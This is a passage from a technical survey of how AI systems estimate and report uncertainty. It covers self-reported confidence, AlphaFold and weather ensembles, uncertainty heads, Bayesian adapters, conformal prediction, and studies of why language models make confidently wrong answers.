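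Among the methods that train a model to give a number, ConfTuner comes closest to testing this. Li and colleagues replaced the request for a percentage with "Please express your uncertainty when providing the answer", and had GPT-4o convert the wording of the replies into numbers. On HotpotQA, these replies had an expected calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.28 for the untrained Llama model given the same request and 0.04 for ConfTuner's percentages. Across five datasets, the wording separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the percentages did. The training therefore carried over from numbers to ordinary phrases, but the model was still asked to express its doubt.

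OpenAI's "confessions", which Manas Joglekar and colleagues described in 2025, also depend on a request. After replying, the model receives another prompt to report whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the original reply, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault. The team trained a version of GPT-5 this way and found that it often admitted faults in its replies, including hallucinations, and that training improved this modestly.

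Rewarding a model for confessing to a hallucination doesn't train it to change its original answer, so a user who never sees the confession is no better informed. A model also can't confess to an error it doesn't detect.

For a product, an instruction in the system prompt to state confidence may be good enough. Users never see the prompt, so to them the model states its confidence by default. Another developer who builds on the same model with a different system prompt may lose this behavior. The approach also works much better for questions with one short answer than for a page of advice.

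To test how much the request matters, researchers could ask an RLCR-trained model plain questions with no system prompt, count how often it states a confidence, and check whether it hedges more on the kinds of questions it more often gets wrong. If the model stops stating its confidence, they could remove the instruction from some training prompts and keep the reward formula the same, so that the model is also rewarded for stating its confidence without being told to.

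## Can uncertainty be built into the system instead of its wording?

A model trained to state its confidence in response to a system prompt may stop doing so when the prompt changes. Developers can avoid this by putting the confidence estimate in a part of the system that runs regardless of the prompt. Models of proteins and the weather already work this way. Similar designs exist for language models, but the error in a paragraph is much harder to measure than the error in a temperature forecast.

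### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids, or residues. It also gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which forecasts how closely the predicted structure around that residue would match one found by experiment. To measure the match, researchers calculate the share of distances from the residue to its neighbours that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then average the four shares. If the shares are 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the residue scores 70.

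During training, the developers calculated this score for AlphaFold's predicted structures and taught a small add-on network to predict the score from the main network's final internal state. Once trained, the add-on doesn't need an experimental structure. A pLDDT of 70 therefore means that the residue is predicted to score 70, not that it has a 70% chance of being in the right place.

AlphaFold also reports a predicted aligned error for each pair of residues, which estimates how far off, in ångströms, one residue would be if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the other. In a protein with two compact parts joined by a flexible link, both parts may have a high pLDDT while the predicted error between them is large. The user then has reason to trust the shape of each part but not their arrangement.

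Jumper and colleagues compared the average pLDDT with the actual score for each of 10,795 recently determined protein chains. The correlation was 0.76, and the fitted line was close to perfect calibration. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues later checked predictions against maps from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely, but even some very high-confidence predictions differed from the maps in small details and in how whole parts of the protein were oriented.

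Weather forecasters express uncertainty by running many forecasts. GenCast, a DeepMind model published in *Nature* in December 2024, starts from two recent states of the atmosphere and some random noise, and generates the state 12 hours later. It repeats this step to cover 15 days. Different noise gives a different forecast. If 15 of 50 forecasts have rain at a location, the chance of rain there is 30%.

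Ilan Price and colleagues tested GenCast on the weather of 2019. They compared it with the leading conventional ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. GenCast did better on 97.2% of them. The measure was the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for which lower is better:

score = average |forecast − outcome| − ½ · average |forecast − other forecast|

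The second average runs over all pairs, including each forecast paired with itself. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 12 degrees. Two forecasts of 10 score 2. Forecasts of 10 and 14 are also off by 2 degrees each, but they get a better score of 1 because their spread allowed for the error. Too much spread makes the score worse, so forecasts of 0 and 24 score 6. Later models, including Google's WeatherNext 2 (2025), are trained directly on this score.

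Predictions in both fields are easier to grade than open text because the outcome is a measurement. A program can calculate the size of the error without interpreting what the prediction means. Each residue or point on the map also counts as a separate graded example, so there are a huge number of them. To grade a paragraph, someone has to separate its claims, decide which wordings mean the same thing and check each claim against a source. Most of the designs for language models are ways to avoid these steps.

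### A token for not knowing

Roi Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 to add a token to the vocabulary that means "I don't know". Ordinary training aims to put all the probability on the token that actually comes next. In their method, when the model's favourite token is wrong, part of the target moves to the new token:

share moved = Π · (1 − p(right token) / p(favourite token))

Π is the largest share of the target probability that the developer allows to move to "I don't know". Suppose the engineer's birth year were a single token, and the model put 60% on 1961 and 10% on the true year, 1963. With Π at 0.5, the share moved is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.6) = 0.42. The training target is then 58% on 1963 and 42% on "I don't know". If the model's most probable answer is correct, nothing moves, and an extra penalty discourages the model from using the new token.

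The share is largest when the model is confident and wrong, so the method targets confident errors, which repeated sampling can't detect. It needs no marked questions, because any text supplies its own next token. Cohen and colleagues further trained several existing models this way. On factual questions and sentence completions, the models used the new token in many places where they would otherwise have made mistakes, and they lost only a little of their knowledge. Using the token adds almost no computation, though the extra training requires a substantial amount.

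One drawback of grading predictions against the training text is that the model learns to use the token to signal uncertainty about wording as well as facts. For example, the next word after "The engineer was" might be "born" or "educated", but training counts either prediction as an error if the text uses the other word.

### Confidence tokens

Self-REF, a method by Yu-Neng Chuang and colleagues (2024), adds two tokens, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident", and places them after the answer:

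1. The model answers questions whose correct answers are known.
2. A program appends the "confident" token to right answers and the "unconfident" token to wrong ones.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on the results, but block the training signal from the text of the wrong answers, so that the model learns to label mistakes without learning to repeat them.

The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of the two confidence tokens. If the "confident" token has a probability of 56% and the other has 24%, the score is 0.7. This avoids reading confidence from the answer's own token probabilities, which depend on its wording. It requires one extra token per answer.

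Chuang and colleagues found that these scores worked better than stated percentages or ordinary token probabilities for deciding when to decline a question or pass it to a larger model. Because the labels record whether answers were right or wrong, the score estimates reliability. It can become outdated if the model changes after labelling. Training with rewards for stated confidence avoids this problem.

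### Heads that read the network

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and attach an uncertainty head, a small network that takes the model's internal states as input. The add-on for P(IK) was an early example. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) sets out what such an add-on should do for image models. Most importantly, it must not make the main model less accurate, which a head that only reads the model's states cannot do. Its estimates should also carry over to new data and tasks, and it should need little extra time or memory.

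In 2025 Artem Shelmanov and colleagues released heads for models in the Mistral, Llama and Gemma 2 families. They had each model write long answers, used another language model to help label each claim as supported or not, and trained a head to predict the labels. The heads rely mainly on the model's attention, the record of which earlier words the model drew on for each new one. The heads detected false claims better than methods that need no labels, including on kinds of prompts and in languages they were not trained on.

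Two later projects in 2025 extended this approach. Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Jingwei Ni and colleagues used heads with fewer than 10 million parameters to check individual steps of reasoning. The heads matched or beat separate checking models up to 810 times their size.

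Like other probes, heads take almost no compute to run, but they need access to the network, and each language model needs its own head. The weak point is the training data, because a head trained on another model's labels will also learn that model's mistakes.

### Plausible versions of the model

Unlike heads, which learn from marked answers, Bayesian and ensemble methods estimate what the training data leave undecided. Training ends with one set of weights, but many others would have fitted the data about as well. If they all agree on a new question, the data probably determine the answer, but if they disagree, the model's answer depends partly on chance.

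The most direct method is to train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions differ. Each network has to be trained from scratch (*Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks*, 2026). Five networks therefore take about five times as much computation to train as one, which is prohibitive for a large language model.

Ian Osband and colleagues reduced this computation with epistemic neural networks. Their "epinet" is a small network that receives the main network's internal state and a random input. Each random input gives a slightly different prediction, as if it came from another member of an ensemble. The main network runs once, and only the epinet runs again for each random input. Training uses the ordinary loss, averaged over many random inputs. A fixed random component keeps the predictions different where there is little data.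 In their tests, a network with an epinet outperformed ensembles of hundreds of networks while using far less computation.

They also argue that a system should predict several outcomes together. Suppose one coin is fair and another has the same face on both sides, but nobody knows which face. The chance of heads is 50% for both. The chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other, so joint predictions separate chance from missing knowledge. In 2022 the same group used an epinet to pick the training examples that the language model BERT was most unsure about, and BERT reached its usual performance with half as many labelled examples. The experiment tested a way to choose training data, so it doesn't show that an epinet would make a chatbot's answers more trustworthy.

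For larger models, researchers mostly vary a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but an adapter of rank 8 adds only 65,536. In Laplace-LoRA, developers train the adapter as usual, then estimate how far its weights could move before the fit gets noticeably worse. They average the model's predictions over that range. According to *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026), Laplace-LoRA corrects some of the overconfidence that fine-tuning causes and gives more probability to the right answers.

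Later methods differ mainly in how they find the range:

- *BLoB* (2024) learns each adapter weight's average and its uncertainty together during fine-tuning.
- *Training-free Bayesianization*, by Haizhou Shi and colleagues (2024), takes a finished adapter and widens the random variation until performance on a small set of examples begins to suffer.
- *ScalaBL*, by Colin Samplawski and colleagues (2025), confines the variation to a few directions and needs only about 1,000 additional parameters.

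The additional parameters add little overhead, but sampling adds a lot because averaging over ten versions of an adapter takes about ten passes through the network for each prediction. McGill University's *McGill researchers develop a more efficient way to identify when AI responses* (2026) announces a method that reduces the memory and training needed for uncertainty estimates without loss of performance, so the overhead may fall further.

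The University of Manchester's *Building safer AI for cars and medical devices* describes Credal Bayesian Deep Learning, a method intended for self-driving cars and insulin pumps. It uses several Bayesian models to produce a set of probabilities (a "credal" set) rather than a single average. Yang and colleagues instead prompt a language model to state a range.

All the versions of an adapter share the same original model, so they will probably agree on its confident errors.

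### The method behind an October 2026 report

In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) presented a new method as a step towards AI that can show users how wrong it might be. The method was probably Edeling and Coveney's, which appeared the same month, as Roger Highfield is a science writer who often works with Peter Coveney. Their earlier *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI* (Coveney and Highfield, 2025) listed the lack of uncertainty estimates among the faults of current AI systems.

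Like Laplace-LoRA, the method starts from a finished network and asks how far its weights could plausibly move. Steep directions are those in which a small change makes the fit much worse, so the data determine the weights well there. Edeling and Coveney keep only a few of the steepest. Along each one, the variance of the weights is

variance = 1 / (β · steepness + 1 / prior variance)

where the prior variance is how uncertain the weights were before the data arrived, and β sets how much the data count. In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows with the number of training examples. Edeling and Coveney leave that number out. With a steepness of 1, a prior variance of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, their variance is about 0.01 however many examples there are. The standard variance with 1,000 examples is about 0.00001.

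This choice made a large difference in their tests. They added directions until the network's 90% intervals contained at least 90% of held-out data. For a noisy curve with 50 training points, their version needed 2 directions and the standard one needed 31. With 1,000 points, their version still needed 2, while the standard one needed 43 and gave poor predictions. On data about the strength of concrete, with a network of about a million weights, their version needed 3 directions. The standard version's intervals contained only about 60% of the data after 50 directions.

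The reported coverage for concrete is less impressive than it sounds, because the same held-out samples were used to choose the number of directions and to measure coverage. The formula also leaves out the number of examples, which amounts to treating the whole training set as one observation, so the uncertainty no longer shrinks as training examples are added. Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that it should shrink under the standard method, but defend their version as a better approximation when only a few directions are kept.

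Edeling and Coveney's one test on a language model used a small network of 1.6 million weights that writes chemical formulas as strings of characters. Normally, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid molecules. When they varied the weights along one, two and three directions, the number fell to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435. With the standard formula, it hardly changed. They only wanted to see how sensitive the network was and didn't expect calibration to improve, since it was already reasonably calibrated. But the drop shows a difficulty for any text generator, because small changes to the weights can accumulate over a long string, and the "plausible versions" of the model may then write nonsense. Edeling and Coveney leave fine-tuned chatbots to future work.

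### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees how often the system will be right. Conformal prediction does, in a limited sense, and works with any model that gives a score. It returns a set of answers instead of one. Suppose a model chooses among several options and the developer accepts an error rate of 10%:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers that the model hasn't been trained on.
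2. For each, calculate a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The rank is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, rounded up if necessary.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two. When it gives one option 97%, the set contains only that option. The size of the set shows the user how unsure the model is.

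The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the new question and the other 99 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new question's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a bad model's sets are so large that they are of little use.

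The 90% is an average over questions. If the answer sets contain the right answer for every easy question but only half of the hard ones, and a fifth of the questions are hard, the average is still 90%. The figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the actual rate for a particular calibration set is typically within about 3 points of 90%. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set.

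One response is to calibrate separately for different groups. Chicago Booth's *How AI Can Make Smarter Predictions* describes a diagnostic method developed by a team that includes Veronika Ročková. The method sorts past patients with known diagnoses into a "tree" by features such as fever or cough, then scores each possible diagnosis for a new patient. A guarantee can hold within each group if the group has its own cut-off and enough past cases.

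A long answer has no short list of options to choose from, so Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) used conformal prediction to remove claims instead. Their method splits each calibration answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, and people mark which claims are true. It then records the score of the most confident false claim in each answer, or 0 if every claim is true. With 99 calibration answers, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of these recorded scores, and the system deletes every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above it. At least 90% of the shortened answers should contain no false claims. Suppose a biography of the engineer has a confidence of 1 for her nationality, 0.6 for her birth year and 0.3 for her university. With a cut-off of 0.7, only the nationality remains.

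On biographies, factual questions and maths problems, the method guaranteed 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original text. But false claims with high confidence scores limit how much text it can keep. If 10 of the 99 calibration answers contain a false claim with the maximum score, the cut-off is that maximum and the system deletes everything. The guarantee still holds, because an empty answer contains no errors.

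John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2024) addressed both the averaging and the deletions. Their guarantee holds for chosen groups of prompts, and it can be set to a lower level of correctness on harder prompts to keep more of the answer. Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) adapted the filter to reasoning, where deleting one step can leave a later step without support. Their filter keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on. It reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

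Once the cut-off is set, applying it takes almost no computation. Most of the work is in marking the calibration data and computing the confidence scores, which may require sampling several answers.

### Training on noise before data

Cheon and Paik (2024), at the Korean university KAIST, tried to prevent overconfidence at an earlier stage. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, they found that a network can already be highly confident when its weights are still random and it has learned nothing. They suggest that some of this confidence survives later training. A revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration".

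One remedy for overconfidence is to train the network briefly on random inputs with random labels before it sees any real data. Because the labels are unrelated to the inputs, the network's average loss is lowest when it gives every label the same probability. With ten labels, that loss is ln 10, or about 2.30. A network that put 91% on one label and 1% on each of the others would have an average loss of about 4.15. Training therefore pushes confidence down to about 10%, the level of chance.

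Cheon and Paik tested this on networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. With six layers and 4,000 training images, ordinary networks were overconfident. Networks that had first trained on noise were more accurate, and the difference between their average confidence and their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The benefit was greatest in deep networks trained on little data. The extra training is short, and the finished network needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

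KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability* suggests that the method could help generative AI and nearly all deep learning models. That seems doubtful for chatbots, since much of their overconfidence appears in post-training, long after the network first sees real data.

### How the designs do on the working test

The table applies the five conditions for a first-class output to each design, assuming that a developer has switched it on:

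| Design | Given unasked | Tied to a claim | Built for the purpose | Readable | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weather ensemble | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a probability | Yes |
| "I don't know" token | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Confidence tokens | Yes | Short answers only | Yes | If displayed | Yes |
| Uncertainty heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | If displayed | Yes |
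| Epinets and Bayesian adapters | Yes | Short answers only | Yes | If displayed | Partly |
| Conformal prediction | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Noise training isn't in the table because it adds no output. It only makes the probabilities that a classifier already reports more accurate.

The "I don't know" token belongs to a position in the text, which may not be where a claim is made, and its probability doesn't estimate anything a user could name. With Bayesian methods, evaluators can check the averaged probability against right and wrong answers, but not the disagreement between versions of the model, because no outcome shows how much they should have disagreed. A conformal set or a filtered answer is produced for one question, but its 90% measures how often the procedure succeeds across many questions, so a developer who printed "90% certain" next to each remaining claim would be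 misreporting it.

Uncertainty heads come closest to AlphaFold's design, since both use a small network to score each part of the main network's output. Users see these scores only if the developer displays them, for instance by shading doubtful claims.

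## Does the stated uncertainty show how often the model is right?

A model can report its confidence accurately and still mislead the user when it repeats the same wrong answer every time, such as one wrong birth year for the engineer in all ten conversations. How well the model's reported confidence predicts whether its answer is right depends on how common these confident errors are, and on whether anything inside the model distinguishes them from right answers.

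### How common confident errors are

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort a model's wrong answers by whether it knew the right one and how certain it was of the wrong one:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They looked mainly for certainty misalignment, in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The search had three steps:

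1. The model answers each question six times. If all six answers are right, it counts as knowing the answer.
2. The researchers ask again with a different prompt, such as one that tells the model to be accurate or one that imitates a hesitant user.
3. If the new answer is wrong, they measure the model's certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the runner-up, or semantic entropy.

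The new prompts turned between 4% and 14% of the known answers into wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate answers. Between 9% and 43% of these errors counted as highly certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

Those percentages are shares of a small group of errors, not of all the questions the models knew. Under realistic prompts, Mistral 7B gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions items it knew, and it gave about 40% of those wrong answers with high certainty, as measured by token probability. It was therefore confidently wrong on a little under 4% of the questions it knew. On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives about 1%.

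"Highly certain" is also a fairly loose label. The researchers set the threshold wherever it best separated right answers from wrong ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same kind of error, reports a threshold of 0.5 for one test of Mistral, so an answer with a probability of 0.51 would have counted as highly certain. Post-training made confident errors a more serious problem. About a fifth of the post-trained model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, compared with at least 0.5 for the same share of the base model's errors.

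Neither study measures how common confident errors are overall, because both leave out questions the model can't answer. In *HACK*, the models failed all six attempts on about 30% of TriviaQA and more than 60% of Natural Questions. Confident guesses on those questions could well outnumber the errors the researchers counted.

The errors they did count go away when someone rewords the question, which is useful. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls such an error a "semantic illusion" and uses "confabulation" for a question that the model gets wrong in every wording without expressing doubt. The second term can be confusing because, according to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), Farquhar's group used it for the errors that semantic entropy targets and treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem.

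A developer could estimate confidence from several wordings of a question instead of repeating one, because the wording affects which mistakes a model makes. Confident mistakes, however, are more likely than others to recur when the wording changes. With Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for equally large random samples of its errors.

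### Errors that survive repetition

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors that a model repeats when a question is asked again in the same words. They took the model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error.

In tests on science and trivia questions with Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but errors repeated across samples stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. If that trend continues, confident errors will make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, so hedging that faithfully reflects the model's uncertainty will flag a smaller share of them.

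The test makes models look more consistent than they are in ordinary use, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and another answer the other 20%. At 0.5, the wrong answer comes up 94% of the time, and all 15 samples agree in about 40% of trials. Some of the errors the test counted would probably vary between samples under normal settings.

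The researchers then measured how well several methods could tell each kind of error from right answers. The figures are the lowest and highest AUROC across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
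| Probe, same set of questions as in training | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, the other set of questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probes on two models, the other set of questions | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, since samples that all agree have the lowest possible entropy. The probes did worse on these errors than on others but well above chance, so the network's state after such an error differs somewhat from its state after a right answer.

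That difference may have little to do with self-knowledge. For the last row of the table, the researchers showed each question and answer to another language model and trained a second probe on that model's activations. When Qwen2.5 7B answered science questions, a probe on its own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B, which had read the answers but not written them, reached 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. Even a probe on a reader with 3 billion parameters reached 0.81. When the reader was Qwen2.5 72B, the best combination gave no weight to the probe on the answering model. These probes seem in large part to detect how plausible the answer is, which any well-informed reader could judge.

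A second model is still a practical check on confident errors, because models rarely share them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The check requires running the second model on every answer.

### What a model learns when trained to predict its accuracy

In principle, training on answers marked right or wrong could teach a model to recognise its confident errors. To examine what such training teaches in practice, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to forecast their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them (*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*).

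The questions came from MMLU-Pro, from a collection of medical exam questions called MedMCQA, and from a program that generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and arithmetic each had a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five datasets with MedMCQA. The researchers kept whole subjects out of training to use in the test, including philosophy and history from MMLU-Pro and ophthalmology from MedMCQA.

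The multiple-choice format let them calculate two quantities exactly, without sampling. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency is how far it concentrates its probability, wherever that lands:

consistency = 1 − entropy / ln(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 91% and each of the others 3%. Its consistency is 0.71 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.91 if the 91% option is right and 0.03 if another one is. A forecast that follows consistency is the same in both cases, so it misses confident errors.

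Training added an adapter and a linear probe at the end of the network, and penalised the squared difference between the forecast and the true accuracy. The model could no longer answer questions with the adapter switched on, so a product would need to switch between answering and forecasting.

Before training, the percentages that models stated had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out subjects. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the earlier percentages were written in text and the later ones came from the probe. The researchers also gave post-trained assistants plain text without their usual chat format, which may have lowered the correlation before training.

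On the medical questions, in the first of five training runs, Qwen3.5 9B's forecasts correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). When the model reliably chose a wrong option, its forecast was much too high. It never forecast less than 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions. The correlation with accuracy was still high because most of a competent model's consistent answers are right.

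On arithmetic with four options, the same model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. To find out why, the researchers tested every model on all five datasets. The table shows the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, averaged over the ten models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
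| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medicine | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Models trained on other subjects also followed consistency on arithmetic questions, so arithmetic itself does not seem to explain the difference. Yax and colleagues attribute it to the similarity between the training and held-out problems. The held-out problems were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training problems included additions and subtractions of the same size as well as harder multiplications. No other subject in MMLU-Pro is that similar to philosophy.

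They checked this explanation on single questions, using another model to measure the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more the forecast resembled consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

On all the datasets, forecasts followed consistency from early in training onwards. On MMLU-Pro and medicine, the models learned to predict their accuracy only later, and only on the training questions, which they saw eight times in this experiment. By the end, their accuracy forecasts for those questions were almost perfect, while their forecasts for held-out subjects still followed consistency. The models had apparently memorised which training questions they got wrong. On arithmetic, forecasts began to follow accuracy more than consistency almost at once.

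A probe at the end of the network might only pick up how concentrated the output probabilities are about to be, so the researchers retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network. On medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B's forecasts still followed consistency (0.88) more closely than accuracy (0.76). On arithmetic, the advantage for accuracy fell to 0.02 on average. Information about consistency is thus already present midway, while predicting accuracy seems to depend on later layers.

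Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge because it depends on a property of the model's own state, which is available for any question. Accuracy tracking is more like an outside observer's knowledge of someone, which is based on a record of past performance and limited to the subjects in that record. They conclude that calibration training may not teach models to detect confident errors in general.

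The experiments tested only small models with compressed weights, which answered factual multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The models therefore couldn't check an answer against other things they knew, as a model that reasons can. Arithmetic was also the only subject where stated uncertainty still tracked accuracy in a held-out category. The number of digits shows how hard a sum is, so similarity to the training questions may not fully explain that result.

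In *Too Consistent to Detect*, probes trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse, scored 0.69 to 0.79 at spotting self-consistent errors. A probe that could follow only consistency on unfamiliar questions would do no better than chance, so these probes seem to detect something more. However, they read the network's state after the answer, and judging a finished answer may be easier than predicting whether an answer will be right. Trivia and school science may also be more alike than medicine and arithmetic are. Some confident errors can therefore be detected from the network's internal state, but a forecast made before answering, on a new subject, seems likely to miss most of them.

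### The price of declining and the case for hedging

In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, including those it declined. Out of 100 questions, the model would at first get 75 right and 25 wrong. After withholding answers, it would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers a user saw would still be wrong. With the same score distributions, bringing errors down to 5% of the answers given would mean withholding about 97% of the right ones, though that figure depends heavily on how the simulated scores behave near the top of the scale.

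Yona and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for faithfulness while they continue to add knowledge. If a model gives a hundred answers with 60% confidence and 60 are right, stating them all flatly presents 40 errors as facts, while declining to give any of them withholds 60 right answers. Hedging keeps the 60 right answers and warns the user that any of the hundred may be wrong. Yona and colleagues propose to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states without a suitable warning. Hedging well only requires the model to detect that its confidence is 0.6 and choose words to match, even if it is not right 60% of the time.

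The new definition changes what counts as a hallucination but not the number of wrong answers. The example also assumes that confidence is calibrated. For the engineer's birth year, answers with 60% confidence were right only 40% of the time, so a hedge faithful to the model's confidence would be too mild. A developer who knew this could train the model to sound 40% sure, but its wording would then match its reliability instead of its confidence. A miscalibrated model's wording can't match both, and reliability is more useful to a user who only wants to know the birth year.

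Results from October 2026 also suggest that models can lose fewer right answers by declining than the simulation implies. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions right. If it could have matched the most accurate model's 68% by answering everything, then declining lost it about 13% of its right answers and reduced its errors from 32% to 5%. In the simulation, a smaller reduction in errors, from 25% to 5%, lost about 28% of the right answers even at an AUROC of 0.85.

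Faithfulness still looks like the more attainable goal for most models, as Yona and colleagues argue. It is weakest as a long-term solution because it doesn't address self-consistent errors, the kind that persisted in larger models.

### What the theorem on calibrated models proves

Yona and colleagues also appeal to a 2024 theorem by Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which they summarise as showing that a calibrated model must make things up when it generates facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could infer from other facts.

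"Calibrated" here describes the probabilities with which a model produces statements, not the confidence it puts into words. Suppose the training text leaves 50 birth years equally likely for the engineer. A calibrated model gives each of them 2%, so if it names a year, it is wrong 98% of the time. The theorem still allows it to add that it is only 2% sure, which would be both faithful and accurate. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" can also avoid these wrong answers, as it can under the theorem that Kalai and colleagues later proved about base models.

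The theorem gives no reason to think that a model can't tell its guesses from its knowledge. In this example, the even spread over 50 years would be an excellent warning. Yona and colleagues also cite proofs that no computable model can learn every truth. These imply that some errors will remain, but they don't determine how many of them a model could flag. The claim that models discriminate poorly has to rest on measurements.

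### Whether better probes could find more

Some researchers think the measurements reflect poor tools, and that models encode more correct information than anyone has yet extracted. Simhi and colleagues cite *Inside-Out* (2025), a paper on hidden factual knowledge, as part of growing evidence that a model can encode an answer and still fail to give it.

Their own steering experiments support this. They steered the models towards the activations typical of right answers while the models answered TriviaQA questions. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had shown it could answer, and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had always got wrong. Steering adds no facts, so the corrected answers must have been available in the network. But about four-fifths or more of the errors remained, even on questions the model had answered correctly six times out of six.

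*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports that a model often gives the right answer substantial probability when it goes wrong. A model is almost certain of most tokens it writes, and its uncertainty is concentrated at a few steps where the answer is still open. In nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models of 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 16% to 47% of wrong outputs came after the model had given the right concept a probability of at least 0.2. This is good evidence that models have knowledge they don't use, but it helps least with confident errors, because a model that gives the right concept a 20% chance would produce it about once in five tries, and repeated sampling would already show some doubt.

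Another reason for optimism is that a model may evaluate an answer separately from producing it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) borrows a distinction from the neuroscience of decisions. In a first-order system, one signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. Suppose such a system gives 1961 a probability of 0.6 and 1963 a probability of 0.3. It answers 1961, and the probabilities may indicate some doubt about that answer, but they give no grounds for preferring 1963.

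In a second-order system, confidence comes from a partly independent evaluation of the answer. When the network reads its answer back, it might rate 1963 as a better fit, and it could then report or correct the mistake. The paper attributes models' ability to detect their own errors to this separation between answering and evaluating. The paper builds on the finding that Gemma stores an evaluation of its answer at the line break.

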